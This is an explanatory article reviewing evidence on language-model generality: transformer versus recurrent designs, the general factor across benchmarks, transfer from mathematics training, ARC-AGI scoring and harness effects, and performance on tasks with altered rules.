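Transformers learned to do this only if the training data had two properties that ordinary text also has. Characters had to come in clusters, with the same one appearing several times in a sequence, much as an unusual surname recurs within one news article and then disappears for months. There also had to be many different characters, each rare.

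Most of the transformers either memorised labels or learned from the examples, but not both. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages.

The team then tried a simple recurrent network and an LSTM with the same number of layers and parameters as the transformer. They searched widely for good training settings, but neither network ever did better than guessing. Chan and colleagues concluded that both the data and the design are needed.

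This is the most direct evidence that the transformer contributed to generality and did not just make training cheaper. But the networks were small, and an LSTM can learn from examples if researchers train it specifically to do so. The LSTM did not pick up the skill without that training, whereas GPT-3 did.

### Better data and more computing power

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computation used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was by far the largest of the improvements in method that the team could account for, but the transformer's advantage depends on the growth in computation. With the amount of computation used in 2012, a transformer would have been only modestly better than an LSTM.

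Data has improved a great deal too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published model designs from different years with public text collections from different years, trained small models on each combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from 2019 text to 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times as much computation, while moving from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's was equivalent to using only 3.7 times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data.

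Patel and Han tested only transformers, so their result does not show how the transformer compares with earlier designs. It shows that later refinements of the transformer helped small models less than better text did. They also warn against dismissing the work on design, because much of it made very large training runs possible, for example by stopping training from breaking down as models grew.

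### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Newer recurrent designs avoid the LSTM's problem with hardware, which makes them a better test of whether attention is necessary. The best known is Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. Like an LSTM, it keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token, but it does so only by multiplying the memory by a number *a* and adding a number *b*. Neither number depends on the layer's previous output, so the layer can calculate both for every position at once.

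This lets the chip merge updates. Multiplying by *a*₁ and adding *b*₁, then multiplying by *a*₂ and adding *b*₂, gives the same result as multiplying once by *a*₁*a*₂ and adding *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂. The chip can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 updates take about 10 rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. The study came from the chip company Nvidia, and Gu and Dao were among its authors. The team trained all the models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same text. MMLU is a set of exam questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

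| Training text and test | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion tokens: average of five common tests (%) | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| 1.1 trillion tokens: MMLU without examples (%) | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| 1.1 trillion tokens: MMLU with five examples (%) | 46.3 | 29.2 |
| 3.5 trillion tokens: average of five common tests (%) | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| 3.5 trillion tokens: MMLU without examples (%) | 45.7 | 47.3 |
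| 3.5 trillion tokens: MMLU with five examples (%) | 50.1 | 48.7 |

Mamba-2 matched or beat the transformer on the common tests. On MMLU, it was barely better than guessing after the shorter training but nearly caught up with the transformer after the longer one. Even then, five examples in the prompt raised Mamba-2's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the transformer. The Mamba models also still had difficulty looking up a number in a long phone book, however much text they trained on. A fixed-size memory cannot hold every entry, and the model cannot predict which one it will need.

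*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM that can train in parallel. Over 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same amount of computation. When the team gave each design its best balance of size and data, models of equal size had nearly the same loss. The xLSTM's advantage came from its memory, which takes less computation than attention and so left more for a larger model.

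The team includes the developers of the xLSTM, and they measured only loss, a measure that also made Mamba look better at using examples than it was. Even so, the result limits what the comparison with the old LSTM shows. The transformer had a growing advantage over the recurrent networks of its time, but a better recurrent network does not seem to fall behind in the same way.

### Models that use both

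A small amount of attention repaired most of Mamba's weaknesses. Waleffe and colleagues also built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 ordinary network layers and 4 attention layers. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. A version adapted for long inputs could find any number in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

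Developers have since built large models in a similar way. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 among the models that use full attention in only a minority of their layers. The other layers either attend only to a window of recent tokens or use "linear attention", which compresses all the tokens so far into a memory of fixed size. The experimental models in *FG²-GDN* (2026) follow an earlier Kimi design, with three linear layers for every layer of full attention.

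The developers keep some full attention mainly so that the model can find information in long inputs, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers help determine what to look for, and the full-attention layers then retrieve it.

Some theory supports keeping both. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies a task in which a model must apply a series of functions in order. On this task, even an exponentially larger number of linear layers adds very little to what a few full-attention layers can do. The proof covers one artificial task, so it does not show that ordinary work needs full attention, but it is a reason to doubt that linear layers can always replace full attention.

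### What the transformer saved

These results mostly support the view that the step came from large-scale pretraining, which the transformer made practical. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that an LSTM would need several thousand times as much computation to match a transformer trained on a typical 2023 computing budget. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so LSTMs would be roughly six years behind. This is a rough calculation from small experiments, and it assumes that nobody would have found a better design than the LSTM. Mamba and the xLSTM suggest that somebody probably would have, though researchers developed both with the transformer as an example to learn from and a standard to match.

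The evidence is strongest for breadth. At about 8 billion parameters, a model without attention can do most of the standard tests that a transformer with the same training can do. Nobody can be sure this holds for much larger models, because Mamba and the other well-known attention-free language models have less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3.

Attention matters more for learning from the prompt. LSTMs did not learn to do this in Chan's experiment, Mamba-2 gained less from examples than the transformer did, and developers who remove most of the attention from their models still keep some. But a few attention layers may be enough, and a model with so few is only loosely a transformer.

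## Whether gains in one area carry over to others

A model can use one set of parameters for everything and still have learned each of its skills separately. In that case, training it on mathematics would not improve its programming or its French, and what looks like general progress would be narrow progress in many areas at once. Some researchers look for a connection between skills by comparing the test scores of many models, to see whether those that do well in one area also do well in others. Others train a model in one area and test it in another.

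### The general factor

Psychologists have long compared scores in this way. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no such relationship. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests.

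Suppose a hundred models take tests in arithmetic, vocabulary and programming, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.8. If a statistician rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores are spread), the total variance is 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this total as possible. Here it weights the tests equally, and its variance is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, because each test contributes its own variance of 1 plus its correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two. A single number per model therefore accounts for 2.6 out of 3, or 87% of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, the best single number would account for only 1 out of 3, or 33%.

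For any number of tests k that all correlate at r, the formula is

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and twelve would give about 8%. A high share is therefore easier to reach with few tests than with many, which matters when comparing studies.

### How strong the factor is in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) is the largest study of this kind, with 591 models and 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed those that were close copies of others. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people across a wide range of mental tests. They had chosen the tests to represent four separate abilities (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge),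 but a statistical model with those four abilities did not fit the scores. A model with one general factor, plus a weaker one for reading and knowledge together, fitted much better.

Three other analyses used different models and tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied pretrained models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more varied tests, all from 2023 or later, including playing games and operating a computer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked at major releases from the leading companies.

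| Study | Models | Tests | Variance due to the general factor or first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | | Varies | 40 to 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Recent ones, from a set of 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Krakauer's five were all text problems with short, checkable answers, and nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve came from the same collection of exam questions, MMLU. Epoch AI's tests were the most varied and gave the lowest share. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that their tests were narrower than a full set of human ones and, for example, didn't cover spatial ability. Test length also matters. A program can be given ten thousand questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring,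 and longer tests give steadier scores, which raises correlations. On Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with an earlier study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. It suggests that the tests in this literature may not be varied enough to settle the question. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that covered most human abilities, and a good set for machines might look quite different.

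The general factor is still useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues combined scores on simple tests into three components, which together accounted for about 97% of the variance, and used them to predict how well models would perform multi-step tasks as agents. They predicted GPT-4's results accurately from those of much weaker models. This would not have worked if skill at short questions were unrelated to skill at longer tasks.

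### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, turns the general factor into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the statistical method behind the index. It places models and tests on the same scale, so that each model has a capability and each test has a difficulty. In its usual form, the curve that connects them is

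expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should then get about 27% on it, one at 140 should get 50%, and one at 150 should get 73%. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

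Models from different years can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with IQ, the size of the gaps between scores depends partly on the method's assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point about measures of AI in general.

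The evidence for a single dimension is that the predicted scores mostly match the real ones. The index itself is not evidence, because it was built on the assumption that one dimension is enough. Even a perfect match would not show that one skill helps another, just as a consumer price index can summarise the prices of bread and petrol in one number although neither causes the other to rise. A specialised model may also get a low score on the index despite being excellent in its own field.

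### Why unrelated skills would also correlate

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a strong general factor. Imagine that one team works on a model's chess and another on its translation, with no connection between the two. Eight models get these invented scores:

| | Chess | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| First model from 2023 | 30 | 30 |
| Second model from 2023 | 30 | 40 |
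| Third model from 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| Fourth model from 2023 | 40 | 40 |
| First model from 2025 | 70 | 70 |
| Second model from 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| Third model from 2025 | 80 | 70 |
| Fourth model from 2025 | 80 | 80 |

Among models from the same year, the correlation between chess and translation scores is exactly 0. Across all eight models it is 0.94, because both teams made progress between 2023 and 2025. The first principal component would account for 97% of the variance, even though work on one skill never helped the other.

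Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different tests' rankings of models. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI warned that these figures depend heavily on release dates. Some tests cover models from GPT-2 to late 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

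Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to the scores on each test over time. He then used only the difference between each model's score and the line, which measures how good the model was for its date. The average correlation among the five tests was still 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Among seven models released between April and September 2024, the share was also 77%. So the passage of time explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

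The correction does not remove every cause of this kind. Two models released on the same day may differ greatly in size and training computation, and the larger one will usually be better at most things. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed mainly in how much capability they gained from the same amount of computation. The general factor may therefore largely measure how much useful training a model has had.

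In Ilić and Gignac's data, language models' scores in three groups of specialist knowledge had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with one another. A single underlying ability that grows with training could explain this, but so could shared training data. A model trained on more and better web text learns more law, medicine and history at once, even if learning one subject doesn't help it with the others. The correlations are about what one would expect from models that differ in how much of the same text they have absorbed.

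Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. Spearman thought that a general "mental energy" caused the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without one, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests happen to share some of them. Both theories predict positive correlations, so finding them doesn't show which theory is right.

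Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and said it was unclear whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has learned to do through training. Gignac had argued earlier that the evidence for achievement may be stronger, because a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the person or machine taking it. Krakauer says the 2023 study concluded in favour of achievement, but the study left the question open.

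### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. Customers want models that can do a bit of everything, so developers do all that work, and the scores rise together.

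Gains in one area have carried over to others in some AI systems but not in all. Improving DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made it better at Go and nothing else. When OpenAI made its early GPT models better at predicting text, they improved at many language tasks, including several previously done by specialised systems.

Epoch AI also found a second component, weaker than the general factor. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and many-step tasks, and its models had not become equally good at advanced mathematics. This slightly favours the contingent world, but the component was of borderline statistical significance,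 and a single underlying ability could also exist alongside special training in a few areas.

A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on a task that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders cannot identify such a task without knowing the training data.

### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the general factor that began in the spring of 2024. He divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis for each period, using four tests: general exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

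| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that until early 2024 every company was making its models larger and training them on more text, so all abilities improved together. Companies then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or to use tools. If he is right, what looked like one general ability was partly a result of every company using the same method.

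The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it rests on only four models. With so few, even unrelated tests will look related by chance. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models this would happen far more often, and the first component would on average account for more than half of the variance in four unrelated tests. He acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

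The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models, but tests becoming too easy could also explain it. As the best models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them shrink and depend more on chance, which lowers correlations. Krakauer notes that tests lose their value in this way and that several of his were close to that point. A harder set of tests might have shown a smaller decline.

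Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five tests and looked at the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes the correlations negative. If scores are measured relative to a model's overall level, a model that is above that level on one test has to be below it on another. For five tests with about equal weight, the average has to be near −0.25, whatever the models are like.

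Only a few correlations stayed positive. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that some skills are more closely connected than others, even if there is no general trade-off between them.

### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Test scores alone can't show whether a model got better at programming because it was trained on more programming data. Researchers can rule out that explanation if they train a model only on mathematics and its programming improves.

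Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 publicly available models that developers had trained to reason. Most models that became good at mathematics did not improve similarly in other areas, and some got worse at ordinary tasks. The models whose gains carried over best had usually been trained with reinforcement learning. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, so the team ran a controlled experiment.

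Researchers took a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained two copies only on mathematics, using the same problems for both. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, limited to those with the right final answer. The other wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the answer was right.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
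|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

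After reinforcement learning, the model did better on every test. A copy trained to imitate solutions to the same problems improved at mathematics, science and planning but got worse at everything else tested, sometimes drastically. Whether gains carry over therefore depends partly on how a model learns.

Some of the gains are probably less impressive than they look. Before training, the model got only 10% of the questions right on a reading comprehension test. GPT-2 scored 55 on the same test in 2019, though with more lenient marking, so the model probably scored low more because its answers were in the wrong form than because it couldn't understand the passages. Both kinds of training raised the planning score about sixfold, so it may have been low for a similar reason. A model can learn to finish its reasoning and give a clear answer without getting any better at planning.

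This also affects the team's own measure, the transferability index. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = (average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

A relative gain compares the improvement with the starting score, so a rise from 10 to 28.2 is a gain of 182%, while a rise from 67.7 to 74 is a gain of 9%. The model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 29.3 on the four tests that need little reasoning, and almost nine tenths of that index came from the questions about a passage.

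The results for science and programming are stronger. The model started with reasonable scores on both, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised science by 15 points and programming by 11. The model must have known the rules of programming languages from pretraining, since mathematics problems could not have taught them. The mathematics training probably taught it to work through a problem in steps and notice its mistakes, which helps in any subject where problems have several steps. The team's analysis of the model's wording fits this explanation, because reinforcement learning had mainly changed how readily it used connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation had changed many words unrelated to the reasoning.

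The team suggests that imitation did more damage because it pulled the model toward another model's text. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces, so it changes the model less. Measurements of the two copies' internal calculations and word choices support this. Reinforcement learning therefore did better partly because the model forgot less.

This is one experiment on one fairly small model, but it rules out the strictest version of the narrow view, because some of what the model learned from mathematics helped it with programming. How much carries over is harder to judge, because the same effort spent on programming problems might have raised the programming score by much more than 11 points. If so, a developer who wants a good programming model would still have to train it on programming.

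### Why companies build so many training environments

Developers spend a great deal on training models for particular skills. One method is reinforcement learning in a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a web shop where a model has to place an order and a program checks whether it succeeded. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the demand for these training environments shows how little the models generalise.

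A whole industry now builds environments that teach models to navigate a browser or construct a financial model in Excel. People learn on the job, so they don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon be able to learn this way, the industry's work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have a different small task next week.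 An employee is valuable because nobody has to set up a training programme for each of these tasks.

Patel considers two objections. The first is that companies need this laborious training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that an AI researcher would not need to make good PowerPoint slides, yet companies train models to make them.

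The other objection is that training a skill once is cheaper than having each customer's copy of the model learn it separately. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers. But he thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company and its circumstances, which no developer can supply in advance.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered the argument when Patel interviewed him in early 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that reinforcement learning environments are not meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining was never meant to cover every possible sentence. GPT-1, which trained on a narrow range of literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the web. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern,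 roughly as a statistical program would, though it had never seen that list. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in a similar way as developers extend it from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

Experiments with small transformers give the comparison some support, because they also showed that enough variety in training can give a model a method that works on new tasks of the same kind. But GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1, so the broader text does not explain all of the improvement. That text was also easy to collect, because people had already written the web pages. Someone has to build each training environment and a reliable way of checking the result, so collecting enough of them may take much longer.

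Patel also objected that Amodei was most confident about tasks with checkable answers. He argued that a system that generalised well should not depend so much on these tasks, since people also get better at tasks without checkable answers. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to others, but he gave no figures. He had some doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also accepted that models need far more text than people do, and called this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

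Patel's evidence is indirect, because he uses what companies buy to infer how well models generalise. A company would pay for training in Excel even if its models could already use spreadsheets fairly well, because customers compare products and small improvements are worth a lot of money. People can generalise and still train for particular jobs, as medical students do for years. Unlike models, though, they usually need little practice with each new tool. The spending on training environments is therefore better evidence that models acquire skills inefficiently than that skills do not carry over.

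Epoch AI also considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than its own second component, though it accepts that reinforcement learning might generalise very well. It points out that models can keep improving in every area even if each skill takes separate work, as long as developers have the money and data to train on everything. Progress would then depend on continued investment, because training in one area would do little to improve the others.

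Developers could test Amodei's prediction by training a series of models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, keeping a few very different ones out of training, and measuring how much practice each model needs to learn those. If the model trained on 1,000 environments needs far less practice than the others, it has learned how to learn from its training. If it needs about as much, Patel is right that developers are adding skills one at a time.

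## Performance on unfamiliar problems

Critics of language models often argue that high test scores measure stored skill. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen many of the older problems, or close copies, in training. To test learning more fairly, researchers have used problems that the training data cannot have covered: newly invented puzzles, familiar tasks with changed rules, and mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

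### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet published the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid whose partner is missing. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair shows green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that every area the green lines enclose is yellow. The test taker has to work out this rule and draw the missing grid. An area with even a small gap in its outline stays black, so painting yellow next to green isn't enough.

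Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the test changed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. For example, solvers may have to apply one rule after another or read a shape as an instruction. People need about five minutes per puzzle.

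ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols and has to learn by trial and error how to deal with them.

For years, AI systems did badly even on the original puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger didn't help much. The Foundation reports that the newest ones still did poorly in March 2026 when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

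Reported scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Systems with much less computing power did far worse. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest, which limited entries' computing power, scored 24% and the runner-up scored 16.5%.

### Practising for the puzzles

The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, doubts that these gains came only from better learning. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, so it must have seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material in training.

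That alone proves little, because many of the puzzles have been public since 2019. But the Foundation also describes a way to prepare a model for puzzles it has never seen. A developer has a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same kind, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training data covers the range of possible puzzles so densely that any new one will resemble something in it. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. The colour code shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles, but not how it became so.

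ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Only 25 of its games are public, while 110 are private and deliberately different. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They judged two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

The score depends on how quickly the player learns each game. For each level that a system completes, it is roughly

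level score = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the system needed)²

A system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that finished only the first level of every such game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.7%.

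At the release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. They made almost no progress in the games, although models of that generation had become good at ARC-AGI-2.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games because it had ten people try each game and kept only those that at least two of them finished. OpenAI later estimated from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

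### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the program that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it puts the current grid into the model's input and passes the model's chosen action to the game. It also controls how much of the earlier play is included in the next input. The model loses anything it has learned about the game once that information is no longer in the input.

The Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company, carries forward the notes a model writes for itself but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At every move, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some short notes.

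OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI's own products work this way. The Foundation now also reports results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own method of managing the input.

| Model and games | Standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
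|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, private games (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still a very large gain for models released in the same year. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness, so keeping what the model had already worked out raised its score more than letting it reason longer.

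The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all the same way. The Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who could use their memories during the test. Neither includes advice on how to play.

A harness that does contain such advice can be misleading. The Foundation tested one that researchers had built with a few public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, because it supplied a strategy that happened to suit that game. On another game, the score stayed at 0%.

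*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, also reports that on the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even when the systems won. Instead, models tended either to miss how a game worked or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as a person.

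People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried. The action count also excludes all of Astra's training before its first move.

The Foundation called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not claim that it is AGI. When it released the test, the Foundation had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. Many ordinary jobs have neither property. A manager who tries the same approach with two employees may get opposite results, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it worked.

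### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another way to test a model is to take something it does well and change one rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess and guitar chords. If a model has learned a general method, it should be able to use it under the new rule. If it has mostly learned what usually comes next under the old rule, its score should fall.

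The arithmetic task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 means nine. To add 36 and 45, one adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over. One writes 2, carries 1, and gets 82 instead of the usual 81. The method is the one taught in school, except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten.

| Task for GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Usual rule | Altered rule |
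|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% | 38.6% in base 9 |
| Working out what a short program does | 73.5% | 24.8% if lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 |

To check whether GPT-4 had understood the instructions, the team also asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. It got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the fall.

GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how common a rule was than on how close it was to the usual one. It did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. This is what one would expect if it relied heavily on sums from its training data.

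GPT-4 still scored far above chance on most of the altered tasks, and after 16 worked examples its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

The base 9 study did not test people. Most adults would also make mistakes in base 9 at first, so a fall in the score doesn't by itself separate models from people. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a study by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell that did include people. In one puzzle, "abcd" becomes "abce", and the solver has to say what "ijkl" becomes. The answer is "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The researchers then used an alphabet with "b" and "u" swapped, in which "qrst" would become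 "qrsb". People still did well, but every GPT model in the study did worse.

Later studies found similar weaknesses in models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted what it had learned. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 64.2% and 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models often went back to the familiar facts.

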